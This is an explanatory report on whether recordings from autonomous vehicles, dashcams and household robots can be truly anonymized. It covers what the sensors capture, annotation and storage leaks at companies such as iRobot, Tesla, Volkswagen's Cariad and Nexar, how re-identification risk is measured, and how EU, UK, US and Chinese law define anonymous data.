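# Can training data from vehicles and robots be anonymized?

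## What vehicles and robots record, and what anonymization means

Self-driving cars, connected cars and robots run on software that learns from recordings made in public streets, workplaces and private homes. Many of the people recorded have no dealings with the company that holds the data. Developers who store, share or sell such recordings often describe them as anonymized, which means changed so that nobody could reasonably link them to a person again. The recordings hold much more than pictures, and how hard they are to anonymize depends on what they contain.

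### One minute of recording

A self-driving car traveling down a residential street at 30 kilometers an hour covers 500 meters in a minute. Its cameras film the road, the sidewalk, the parked cars and the fronts of the houses. LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, adds a cloud of three-dimensional points in which a pedestrian appears as a moving shape. Radar measures distance and speed. A satellite receiver gives the car's position, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation, tracks its motion between satellite fixes. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and autonomous vehicles, places these sensors in the physical layer of a driving platform, along with the machinery for steering, braking and propulsion. The CAN bus, the car's internal network, carries signals such as speed, braking and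 steering. When a person is driving, these signals record how hard they pressed the brake and how far they turned the wheel.

Cars also record the people inside them. *Conceptual Context-based Access Control Framework for Improving Privacy in Autonomous Vehicles* (Karataş, Nigussie and colleagues, 2026) sorts a vehicle's data into four groups: the output of its sensors, some of which monitor the driver and passengers; whatever the user enters; reports on the vehicle's performance and faults; and exchanges with other vehicles, roadside equipment and the network. The onboard system adds times and coordinates to the raw sensor streams before it stores them. These additions can help identify someone who is unrecognizable in the image, because a blurry figure leaving a particular home at 7:42 on a Tuesday probably lives there.

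BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026) is a dataset from a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, doing chores in real homes in Southeast Asia under teleoperation, meaning that a person controls the robot, usually from a distance and through its cameras. The robot has a stereo camera on its head and stereo infrared cameras at its wrists, all running at 30 frames a second. The dataset also includes the state of 29 joints, IMU readings and odometry, the robot's running estimate of its own path through the rooms. The chores include restocking a fridge, washing clothes and hanging keys on a hook, so the wrist cameras get a close view of the household's food, laundry and keys. Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) explains that developers train a model on such material by giving it the robot's state and the camera images at one moment, having it predict the next action, and correcting it against what the operator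 did.

Much of the newest robot data is egocentric video, recorded without a robot by a camera that a worker wears while performing a task. Developers later map the worker's movements onto a machine. *RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a 250-gram hat with six synchronized cameras and two IMUs, which employees wear during paid shifts of 6 to 12 hours. One minute of recording yields 10,800 images and 12,000 readings from each IMU, and the compressed video takes up about 180 megabytes. Software then reconstructs the path of the wearer's head, with a median error of three millimeters in motion-capture tests, and the pose of both hands in every frame. Blurring the video does not remove this head and hand data from the dataset.

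Some datasets include sound and others don't. Hughes and colleagues record no audio. The collectors in *$\lambda_0$* (2026) recorded speech, video and body motion while they carried things, tidied and cleaned in everyday places. *Xperience-10M* combines audio with six video streams, depth and full-body motion capture.

### The people in it

The most obvious data subject is the driver, safety operator, camera wearer, or robot operator. A robot's operator may never appear on camera, but the joint readings still follow that person's movements. BitRobot lists "human operating style" among the things that vary from episode to episode.

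Karataş and colleagues argue that consent works badly in autonomous vehicles partly because passengers change from ride to ride, so there is no single fixed person to ask. The same problem arises in homes, with residents and their guests. Hughes and colleagues find that footage recorded at work routinely contains customers, co-workers and passers-by, and occasionally the camera's wearer in a mirror. Street footage adds cyclists, people at windows and car owners, whose number plates may be recorded with a place and a time even when they are not there.

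Every camera wearer in RoboCap-10k signed a consent form, but pedestrians filmed by a car have no practical way to sign one. The car can't avoid observing them, because automated vehicles need constant awareness of other road users to operate safely (Walter, Beskorovajnov and colleagues, 2023, *Mobility Data Anonymization*). That review suggests that research on protecting those road users is thin. It covered 110 publications on anonymization in transport, found in July 2023; 83 dealt with in-vehicle data and only nine with pedestrians.

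### Why developers keep so much

Developers have strong reasons to keep their footage, even though discarding most of it early would better protect the people in it. The plainest reason is that robot data is scarce. Language models could learn from text already on the internet, but Potter notes that no equivalent public stock exists for robots. Teleoperation occupies a robot and a person for every hour of data, and only some of that data is good enough to use. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 collectors needed 12 months to gather 350 hours of data for DROID, a robot dataset.

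More data also improves models predictably. *EgoScale* (2026) reports a log-linear relation between hours of human video, up to 20,854, and a model's error on examples held back from training, meaning that each doubling of the data lowers the error by about the same amount. Lower error went with better performance on a real robot.

The variety of training data may matter more than its volume. Amirian and colleagues cite studies in which robots coped better with unfamiliar settings as the number of training environments and objects grew, while extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Collectors therefore have a reason to record more homes, workplaces and people, with a little footage from each, which makes privacy harder to protect. Their own dataset follows this pattern, with 12,227 contributors and a median of 21 minutes per person.

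Developers also want the original streams because labels such as hand positions are only estimates, and the software that produces them keeps improving. Hughes and colleagues release all six camera streams, with faces blurred, so that others can check the labels and regenerate them later. This isn't possible with a dataset that keeps only a headset's real-time tracking. Reprocessing an old archive has also become quick. When NVIDIA announced an open dataset for robots and cars, it said that its software could process 20 million hours of video in two weeks, compared with 3.4 years on unoptimized conventional processors. All these reasons favor keeping the recording for as long as somebody might build a better model from it.

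Collection has grown accordingly. *500hr-samples*, a sample from Human Archive, which sells this kind of data, covers 5,562 people in homes, hotels, restaurants, factories and other settings. The company says it now takes in more than 2,000 hours a week, or over 100,000 hours a year. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes the release of Human-1M, which pairs egocentric video with continuous head and hand tracking. NVIDIA has another 900,000 hours that it has not released. For driving, Converge Digest reported NVIDIA's plan to extend its open dataset to more than 1,000 cities in the United States and Europe. File sizes give some idea of how much detail the recordings keep. Humaid's *EgoViz-120*, recorded by cleaning, kitchen and laundry staff with cameras on their heads and wrists, takes up 7.25 terabytes for 120 hours, or about a gigabyte a minute.

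| Dataset | Hours | Who recorded, and where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoViz-120 | 120 | Cleaning, kitchen and laundry staff at work | Humaid |
| HIW500 | 500+ | Teleoperated humanoid robot in homes | BitRobot |
| HumanVerse | 500 | Collectors in everyday places | *$\lambda_0$* |
| RoboCap-10k | 10,000 | Employees on paid shifts in 11 countries | Hughes and colleagues |
| Xperience-10M | 10,000 | People wearing cameras and motion sensors | *Xperience-10M* |
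| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 12,227 people in their own workplaces and homes | Amirian and colleagues |
| Human-1M, public part | 100,000 | People demonstrating tasks by hand | O’Shei |

RoboCap-10k and HubEgo-100K both carry a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy and redistribute the files. If someone later finds a flaw in the anonymization, the publisher can take down its own copy but not the copies other people have made.

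### What the words mean

Suppose the 50 employees of a bakery wear head cameras, and a robotics company publishes the footage. The company replaces each name with a code, so that one baker becomes W17, and keeps the list that matches codes to names. This is pseudonymization, which removes names and other direct identifiers but leaves a way to link the data back to the person. Karataş and colleagues note that European data protection law can still treat such data as personal for that reason.

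Next the company blurs the faces and deletes the bakery's address. De-identification means removing or masking identifying details like these, whether or not the result is anonymous. The footage becomes anonymous only if nobody could reasonably connect it to the bakers again. That depends on what is left in the footage, so a list of what the company removed is not enough to establish it. Re-identification means linking supposedly anonymous data back to a particular person.

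The remaining data often includes quasi-identifiers, details that name nobody by themselves but identify someone in combination. W17 starts work at four in the morning, kneads left-handed and has a scar across one knuckle. Many bakers start at four, but few of them are also left-handed, and perhaps one of those has the scar. Karataş and colleagues describe the same effect in vehicle data, where each additional parameter reduces the number of people the data could be about. They consider stored data riskier than live data, because a long period of observation gives an analyst more to correlate.

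An observer can compromise W17's anonymity in three ways, which discussions of anonymity tend to confuse. *Singling out* means isolating one person's record from all the others. If only one wearer in the release starts at four and kneads left-handed, an observer can tell that all those hours belong to one person. *Linking* means establishing that two records concern the same person. If another company publishes footage from a night market a year later, and a wearer coded K09 has the same scar and way of turning the head as W17, the observer still has no name but now knows where the baker earns a second income. *Naming* means attaching an identity to the record. If one K09 clip shows a delivery slip with the wearer's name on it, that name also applies to every hour of W17, even if the first company masked its own footage perfectly. A promise only to remove names does not cover singling out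 or linking.

### How researchers score a match

Researchers run a matching experiment to find out how easily somebody could link records. The *gallery* is the set of known identities that the attacker searches. Here the attacker might be the bakery's manager, who has a named reference recording of each of the 50 employees. The *probe* is the unknown record, say an hour of W17. A program compares the probe with all 50 references and ranks them by similarity. The *rank-1 rate* is the share of probes whose best match in the gallery is the right person. A manager who guessed at random would be right one time in 50, so the chance level is 2%.

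A rank-1 rate means little without that baseline. A rate of 20% is ten times chance in a gallery of 50 employees, but no better than chance in a gallery of five people. Larger galleries make the attacker's job harder because each additional person is another possible lookalike, so a rate measured on 50 people will usually overstate what the same program could do against a whole city. But attackers seldom need to search a whole city, because knowing the employer or the street narrows the gallery to a few dozen people.

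The other common measure does not depend on the size of the gallery. Take two recordings of the same person and, separately, two recordings of different people. The *AUROC* is the chance that the matcher gives the same-person pair the higher score; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUROC of 0.95 looks close to perfect, but it does not mean that the manager finds W17 95% of the time. To come out on top, W17's own reference has to beat 49 rivals at once. If it beat each of them with a probability of 0.95, independently of the rest, it would beat them all with a probability of

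$$0.95^{49} \approx 0.08,$$

or 8%. At 0.99 the figure is 61%. Real matchers are less even than this. They recognize some people easily and others hardly at all, which usually makes the rank-1 rate better than the simple calculation suggests. It also means that a modest average can conceal one baker whom the program finds every time.

Each of these scores applies only to a particular test, with particular data and a particular attacker. The manager knows who works the early shift, so he or she needs less help from software than a stranger would. A program that fails on blurred faces may do well on the head movements in the same files. If it fails on both, a better program may succeed next year, when copies of the files are still in circulation. The statement that recordings are anonymized is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies which data it covers, which attackers it holds against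 and for how long.

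## Find out who sees the raw recordings

A claim of anonymization usually applies to the copy that a company publishes or sells. Employees, contractors or volunteers may have watched the original before that copy existed, and the original may still be on a server. Anyone judging the claim needs to know when the company masks the recording and who handles it before then.

### From sensor to training set

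Nexar sells dashboard cameras to drivers and fleets, and images from them to map makers. Nexar's *Privacy Notice for Third Party Provided Services* (2025) covers most of a recording's route, and Malwarebytes' *Nexar dashcam video database hacked* (2025) adds that the cameras upload critical incidents automatically. Annotation, the labeling of objects that a model should learn to recognize, is easier to follow in research. Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2026) explain in *BMD-45* how they prepared 45,986 images from traffic cameras in Bengaluru, India. The labeling works much the same way for these pole-mounted cameras as for cameras in cars.

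| Step | What happens | Masked yet? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Cameras facing the road and the cabin record video, position and motion | No | Nexar |
| Upload | The camera sends critical incidents to the cloud | No | Malwarebytes |
| Storage | Fleet managers can watch rides live or afterward | No | Nexar |
| Annotation | Volunteers draw and correct boxes around vehicles | No | Sharma and colleagues |
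| Quality check | Several people label the same image, and software combines their answers | No | Sharma and colleagues |
| Incident review | Insurers may get collision reports with photos, plates, place and time | No | Nexar |
| Sharing | Map makers or the public get blurred images | Mostly | Nexar, Sharma and colleagues |

### Labeling first, masking later

Sharma and colleagues recruited 568 volunteers through a five-week online challenge. Between three and nine people labeled each image, because comparing several answers catches mistakes. The team waited until the labels were complete before using software to blur the plates and faces and paint over the text that the cameras print on their pictures. The team restricted the unblurred images to "authorized annotators", a group that included the volunteers.

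They labeled the images before masking them so that the labels would be accurate. Cameras mounted high above the road make vehicles look small, and the volunteers had to sort them into 14 classes, which meant telling a hatchback from a sedan by the shape of its rear. The box around a scooter also had to include the rider. The face-blurring software enlarges each face region it detects by 20% before blurring it, and on a distant scooter the blur could hide much of what the volunteer had to outline. Masking the images afterward doesn't affect the labels, because the boxes stay in the same place. Nexar gives another reason for keeping unmasked footage. It uses some of it to improve its own anonymization software, which needs pictures of faces to learn to find them.

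The argument for masking recordings before labeling is that most labeling doesn't require a recognizable person. An annotator can outline a sofa just as well when the face of the man sitting on it is blurred. Masking would also reduce what a leak by annotators exposes, and many people are in a position to leak. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed expert's estimate that preparing an hour of footage for robot training costs 500 to 700 yuan, while recording it costs about 100 yuan. These costs encourage companies to send the work wherever labor is cheap. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* found that workers in the Philippines were classifying footage of people and vehicles from Flock's roadside cameras in the United States.

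A developer can also give masked images to crowd workers and send only the hard cases, unmasked, to a few employees. Sharma and colleagues already had experts label about 3,000 images as a reference set, so a second tier like this would have fit their method.

Masking footage before people review it also has limits, as a 2026 dispute over Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses showed. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Eyes Wide Open*, Meta says it filters footage, including by blurring faces, before human reviewers see it. Annotators at Sama, a contractor in Kenya, said the blurring was unreliable. They told two Swedish newspapers that they had watched people undress, use the bathroom and have sex. Even reliable face blurring would have left the rest of those scenes visible, along with the financial details that Fortune (2026) lists among the material. Sama banned personal devices in its office, as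 Business Standard (2026) reports, which makes footage harder to copy but doesn't limit what annotators see.

UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* reports that the reviewers saw what users had shown to the built-in AI assistant, sometimes after triggering it by accident, but not their ordinary photos and videos. Meta ended its contract with Sama, and the 1,108 affected workers got six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*. Bystanders have since joined the users in a lawsuit against Meta.

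### Leaks by annotators and employees

The best-documented leak from a home robot's training data began with test versions of the Roomba, iRobot's robot vacuum. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), a follow-up to the magazine's December 2022 investigation, reports that testers signed an agreement that let iRobot use their images for machine learning. In it, iRobot promised to vet its outside vendors and hold them to "strict confidentiality". But in the agreements that testers gave the magazine, iRobot never told them that other people would look at the images.

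iRobot sent images to Scale AI, an annotation company that hires workers around the world. In a 2020 project, gig workers in Venezuela labeled objects in people's homes, with the residents' faces visible. They posted at least 15 of the images in social media groups where they talked about their work. One showed a minor and another a woman on the toilet. Those 15 are only the images that reached the journalists; IBM puts the number that iRobot shared with Scale AI at more than two million.

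iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, stressed that the people in the images were employees and paid data collectors who had signed consent forms, and not customers. The company notified those who appeared in the 15 images but did not answer when the magazine asked whether it would notify other participants. It also pointed out that it had encouraged testers to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the rooms where the robot was working. That put one tester in charge of everybody else's privacy in a home where the camera moved around by itself.

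Tesla told its customers that "camera recordings remain anonymous and are not linked to you or your vehicle", in a notice quoted by Kowatek's *Tesla workers shared images from car cameras, including “scenes of intimacy”*. But former employees told Reuters that groups of employees shared clips from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022 (Stecklow, Jin and Cunningham, 2023, *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars*). One clip showed a naked man walking up to a vehicle. The staff's software could also show where a car had made a recording, and so where its owner might live.

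The evidence comes from a small group. Silicon UK's *Tesla Staff Shared Sensitive Customer Images* reports that journalists contacted more than 300 former employees and more than a dozen answered, all anonymously. Fortune (2023) attributes the account of image sharing to nine of them. The number of customers affected is unclear. Tesla did not immediately reply to Fortune's request for comment.

### Leaks from storage

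Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks* reports that configuration errors in two applications at Cariad, the Volkswagen Group's software company, exposed data from 800,000 electric cars. Nobody had to misuse a staff account to reach it. All the cars belonged to drivers who had signed up for online services. The data included precise locations for about 460,000 of the cars (466,000 according to Electrek, 2024). In a question to the European Commission, *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles*, Złotowski (2025) wrote that outsiders could match the vehicle data to the owners' personal data.

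Motor1 reports that the magazine *Der Spiegel* used the exposed data to follow a mayor's car from the town hall to her physical therapist. The magazine also found the 35 electric cars of the Hamburg police, as well as drivers who went to the US air base at Ramstein. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had learned of the exposure from a whistleblower and alerted Cariad on November 26, 2024. Volkswagen and Cariad had 30 days to fix it before the finding became public.

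Nexar promised "stringent access controls" for its unmasked training data in July 2025. In September, 404 Media's *This Company Turns Dashcams into ‘Virtual CCTV Cameras.’ Then Hackers Got In* reported that a hacker had reached terabytes of customers' video, including clips of a parent soothing a baby and someone on a video call. The reporter, Joseph Cox, told KJZZ (2025) that every camera contained a digital key meant only for uploading its own footage, but that the key also gave access to everyone else's. Nexar blurred the images it sold, but this did not protect the recordings that the key exposed.

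Nexar fixed the flaw after Cox asked about it. Another security researcher later told Cox that he or she had warned the company about a week earlier. Cox also contacted four or five Nexar users, and the three or so who replied did not know that the company published images from its customers' cameras on a public map.

A similar flaw turned up in a home robot in February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the servers then gave him owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including live camera feeds, microphones and maps of homes. DJI told Popular Science that it had "resolved" the issue (*Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*). Blurring the footage later for a training set would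 not have protected the people on the live feeds.

### Operators who work inside the home

Some home robots need a live video feed so that people can control them remotely. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reports that NEO, a humanoid robot from 1X, was due to reach American homes at the end of 2026, with operators controlling it at first. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that the first buyers must agree to let employees wearing virtual-reality headsets look around the home through the robot's cameras. 1X also wants the footage for training. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told *The Wall Street Journal*.

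1X has several safeguards, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). The owner must approve each takeover and can declare parts of the home off limits. A ring of light changes color while an operator is active, and the company can blur people in the operator's view. The Jerusalem Post reports that Børnich conceded that a risk of security breaches remains. Blurring people also leaves the letters on the table and the medicine by the sink visible. A blur in the operator's headset doesn't show whether 1X stores unblurred recordings, since software can hide a person on a screen and still save the original file.

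Tau Robotics offers less choice. *Present-Day Developments* (De La Cruz, 2026) reports that the company rents out a humanoid cleaner that a human operator controls, in San Francisco, for $30 an hour. The robot's cameras record the home and what the residents do, and customers cannot turn the recording off during the cleaning, according to *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей* (Antipov, 2026). Residents can leave during the cleaning, but the footage will still show their belongings.

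### How the privacy notices compare

Nexar tells drivers that its training data includes "non-anonymized content" from cameras facing both the road and the cabin, and that only its AI development team can access this content. The data it shares with map makers "mainly consists of anonymized information, but may include residual Personal Data", which can mean locations, faces and license plates. Nexar says users cannot have anonymized data deleted because "we will not be able to trace it back to you". Yet it accepts takedown requests from people who can show that an image identifies them, so it expects some of its anonymized images to identify people.

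1X's *Privacy Policy* (October 27, 2025) covers customers' contact details, payments, website visits, cookies and job applications, but has no section on the robot's cameras or the people who look through them. The policy was written for the website, so a buyer who reads only that page learns nothing about the most sensitive data the robot collects.

Boston Dynamics' *Privacy Policy* covers its robots and says the company collects information "from the products we sell or lease to you with your consent". Here "you" means the customer, but a robot that walks through a warehouse also films the people working there. In a clause that is stricter than usual, the company promises to treat non-personal information as personal once it has combined the two. That could cover a robot's map or motion log stored with a customer's name.

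### What to ask at each step

A worker, a hacker or a journalist revealed each of these failures. The cases therefore don't show how often such failures happen, or whether a company that has had no scandal protects its recordings any better. If annotators share images and nobody tells a reporter, the company appears to have had no failures. What happened to the workers at Sama may discourage others from speaking up.

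An assessor has to ask instead. After the Reuters report, the US senators Markey and Blumenthal wanted to know from Tesla whether it restricted access by policy and by technical measures, why those measures had failed, and whether executives had known. The same questions are useful before anything has gone wrong, and access logs are better evidence than a written policy. The assessor can go through the pipeline in order:

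- What do the sensors record while the vehicle or robot is idle, and can the people nearby tell?
- Which events trigger an upload, and how often do they fire by accident?
- Can any single key or account open more than one customer's recordings? When does the company delete the unmasked originals?
- Who employs the annotators, how many of them see each image, and can they take screenshots? Has anyone measured how much worse the labels get if masking comes first?
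- Do quality checkers see whole recordings or only the disputed images?
- Which employees can search for a clip by place, time or vehicle when they review an incident, and who checks what they searched for?
- What has the company removed from the copy it shares, and who still holds the version with everything in it?

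## Decide what standard the data must meet

Whether a recording counts as anonymous depends on which law applies and, in Europe, on who is holding it. If a carmaker and a university both hold the same blurred copy of the carmaker's footage, it can count as anonymous for one and not for the other.

### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to "an identified or identifiable natural person". It doesn't cover anonymous information, so a company that really has anonymized its footage no longer owes the people in it access or deletion. Under Recital 26, a passage in the preamble, an assessor deciding whether a person is identifiable has to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling them out. Which means are reasonably likely depends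 partly on cost, time and the available technology.

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, turned this into a procedure in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The assessor first decides for whom the data should be anonymous, then checks whether the information relates to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The EDPB gives the example of taxi locations, which a company may collect to plan routes but which also show when a driver takes a break. By the same reasoning, a log of a car's braking can relate to the driver.

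The assessor then checks whether anyone could distinguish that person from others and so treat them differently. A combination of quasi-identifiers can be enough to do this without a name, as with the left-handed baker.

Most disagreements will be about the means. The assessor can disregard a method of identification if it is impossible, if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labor, or if the law prohibits it. The remaining likelihood has to be insignificant, though not zero. The EDPB rejects several easy excuses:

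- A company that can't carry out a technique itself may be able to hire somebody who can.
- A lack of motive is a poor argument, because motives change and people also identify others by accident.
- A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition, since the parties can revise or ignore it.
- Even a real prohibition offers little protection where nobody enforces it.

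Anonymous data can become personal again if a leak or a better technique makes identification likely. The EDPB expects AI agents to lower the cost of many such techniques.

For the technical analysis, the EDPB uses three criteria. *No Record Isolation* and *No Linkage* mean that singling out and linking are not possible. *No Inference* means that nobody can use the data to learn something about an individual that they could not have worked out from general knowledge. Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If the data fail one, they may still be anonymous, but only if further analysis shows that the failure doesn't make anyone identifiable.

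Street video will usually fail No Record Isolation, because people in it dress, walk and carry things differently. Whether it is anonymous then depends on whether the people who can obtain it are able to identify anyone in it. If even one pedestrian among a thousand is recognizable, the company must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles that pedestrian's footage separately.

### Whose knowledge counts

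The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has dealt with this question in three cases. In the first, Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected when federal websites logged his IP address. The address could change with each connection, and only his internet provider knew which customer had used it at a given moment. The court held in 2016 that this kind of address is personal data for the website's operator if the operator can legally get access to the provider's records, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack. The EDPB concludes that if the law provides access to the missing information, an assessor must count that access as a reasonably likely means of identification.

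The second case, the CJEU's *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania CV AB* (2023), concerned vehicles. A German association of parts wholesalers wanted better access to repair data from the truck maker Scania, including its vehicle identification numbers (VINs). A VIN is a unique code for a vehicle, but the registration certificate shows it together with the holder's name and address. The law firm Matheson's *CJEU considers whether Vehicle Identification Numbers constitute “Personal Data”* quotes the court's conclusion that a VIN "becomes personal data as regards someone who reasonably has means" of connecting it to a person. A repair shop that has the certificate has such means, but someone who has only the number may not. Matheson notes that the court did not go as far as saying that only the perspective of whoever holds the data matters.

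The third case, EDPS v SRB, came closer to an answer in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), each comment carried a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could trace to an author. Some commenters complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, agreed.

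The CJEU's *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that pseudonymized data are not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person". The same comments could therefore be personal data for the SRB and anonymous for Deloitte. But the SRB had to tell the commenters about Deloitte either way, because the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the sender's position when it collects the data. The court sent the case back to the lower court. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that keeping the list of codes from Deloitte would not make the comments anonymous for Deloitte if it could identify the commenters by cross-checking other information.

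Cross-checking is a much bigger problem with video than with written comments. A comment on a bank's valuation may contain little besides an opinion, but a street clip without names still shows people's clothes, movements and homes.

The EDPB also draws on Scania and SRB for a strict rule about passing data on. If a holder is reasonably likely to give the data to somebody who may be able to identify the people in them, the data are personal for that transfer, and indirectly for the holder too. For example, a university can't call a blurred clip anonymous just because it recognizes nobody in it, if it then posts the clip where neighbors may recognize the people filmed.

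### Where the European rules stand in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the holder-by-holder view into the GDPR as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The change would have made information non-personal for any holder unable to identify the person, even if a later recipient could. That would have overturned the rule about passing data on. In February 2026 the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged legislators to reject the change, which in their view conflicted with the court's decisions. National governments removed it from their draft the same month, despite objections from the D9+ business federations (2026), which represent companies in 11 member states.

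The governments settled their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymization. The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) that new wording would also clarify when someone is identifiable.

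Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers drafting that position, also opposes a new definition of personal data (Tar, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, 2026). The existing definition therefore still applies and will probably survive, but the package is still contested. A coalition of civil society groups, unions, researchers and companies was still appealing to legislators on November 19 (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

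The EDPB's guidelines are also a draft. The consultation on them ran until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft is a good indication of how regulators will judge a claim that data is anonymous, but the details may change, and the courts make the final decision.

### Britain, the United States and China

The UK kept the European test after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends imagining a *motivated intruder*, a reasonably competent person who wants to identify somebody in the data but starts with no prior knowledge. The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records and can question people who may know more, but has no hacking skills or special equipment and commits no crimes. A company can try this with real people, which makes it more useful than discussing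 likelihood in the abstract. The basic version leaves out some of the most likely attackers, such as a neighbor who already knows the street or a firm with its own matching software, so the assessor has to consider them separately.

In several US state privacy laws, "deidentified" is a legal standard stricter than de-identification in the ordinary sense of masking some details. Under California's law, deidentified information is information that nobody can reasonably use to infer something about a particular consumer or otherwise link to one. The business that holds it must take reasonable measures to keep it that way, commit publicly not to re-identify anyone, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. Virginia has similar requirements. These laws rely on promises much more than the EDPB would allow. Regulators and business partners can enforce the promises, but they don't bind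 someone who steals the data.

China's trial provisions on automotive data security, in force since October 2021, cover companies that need to record people outside the vehicle for driving safety but can't obtain their consent. These companies must anonymize the images before sending them out of the car, for example by deleting the frames that identify people or obscuring the faces. Exterior video that shows faces or number plates also counts as "important data", which companies must store in China and can export only after a government security assessment. China's general privacy law sets a broader standard, under which anonymized information can't identify a specific person and nobody can restore it. It's much harder for an inspector to check whether somebody could still recognize the people than whether their faces are obscured.

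### Absolute or risk-based?

These laws reflect a disagreement about how much certainty anonymity requires. Under an absolute standard, data are anonymous only if nobody could ever re-identify the people in them. Under a risk-based standard, re-identification only has to be very unlikely in the setting where the data will be used.

The best argument for the absolute standard is that the conditions protecting data can change after it is shared. Access controls can fail, as Nexar's did, and nobody can recall footage that has leaked. The company estimates the risk of identification, but the people in the footage bear the harm if the estimate is wrong. The EDPS (2025) defended a less extreme version of this view before the CJEU, arguing that the Banco Popular comments remained personal data because the SRB could identify who wrote them, even if Deloitte never could. Under that rule, a company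 couldn't remove people's rights by sending their data to somebody without the key.

The reply is that nobody can prove what all future technology will be unable to do. Hardly any street video would qualify as anonymous, and a company would gain much less from masking its footage well. The CJEU also did not accept the EDPS's version of the standard as a general rule.

Supporters of the risk-based standard can also argue that legal duties should fall on those who can identify people. A laboratory that can't tell who is in its clips may have to start identifying people to find a pedestrian who asks it to delete her footage. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) also supports the risk-based standard, and complains that the authorities have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

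But a risk estimate can be wrong if the assessor doesn't know what possible attackers can do. The EDPB concedes that its own holder-by-holder method can wrongly classify data as anonymous for this reason. It therefore offers a simplified approach, in which the company ignores the differences between holders and checks whether anyone could identify a person from the data. This approach may lead a company to protect data that are legally anonymous, but it is less likely to miss a risk of identification.

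The choice of standard matters most when access to the data is tightly controlled. Only a limited number of Deloitte's staff could open the SRB's comments, which were on a dedicated server, so it was plausible that nobody there would identify who wrote them. Anyone may keep a published dataset indefinitely, so a careful risk assessment of it comes close to the absolute standard. A developer who wants to rely on the risk-based standard should be prepared to restrict access.

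### One clip, three holders

Suppose a car films a woman in a red coat walking with a crutch past a row of houses. On its servers, the carmaker blurs her face and the number plates, rounds the position to the nearest kilometer and keeps the time, 8:10 on a Monday. It also keeps the original clip. It sends the blurred clip to an annotation firm, which labels it on the carmaker's instructions. The carmaker later publishes the blurred clip under an open license.

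| Test | Carmaker | Annotation firm | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Personal | Personal | Probably personal |
| UK motivated intruder | Fails, because the original is at hand | Depends on the street and on staff access | Probably fails on a quiet street |
| California "deidentified" | Doubtful while it can consult the original | Possible, with a contract | Fails without binding terms for recipients |
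| China's rule for cars | Original breaks the rule if it left the car without consent | Blurred clip probably passes | Blurred clip probably passes |
| Absolute standard | Personal | Personal | Personal |

Under EU law, the blurred clip is personal data for the annotation firm, even though its staff see only that clip. The EDPB reasons that the firm works on the carmaker's behalf, so the carmaker's ability to identify the woman decides the matter for both. Otherwise a company could escape the GDPR by outsourcing. An independent research institute that chose its own purposes would be assessed from its own perspective. If it kept the clip on a closed server and had no realistic way to find the woman, the clip could be anonymous there.

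The public release fails because the woman's neighbors could recognize her, and anyone else could find the row of houses in online street imagery and ask there about a woman with a crutch. The same clip might pass if it had been filmed on a crowded shopping street. California's test raises a separate problem, because standard Creative Commons licenses, like those on RoboCap-10k and HubEgo-100K, contain no promise not to identify people.

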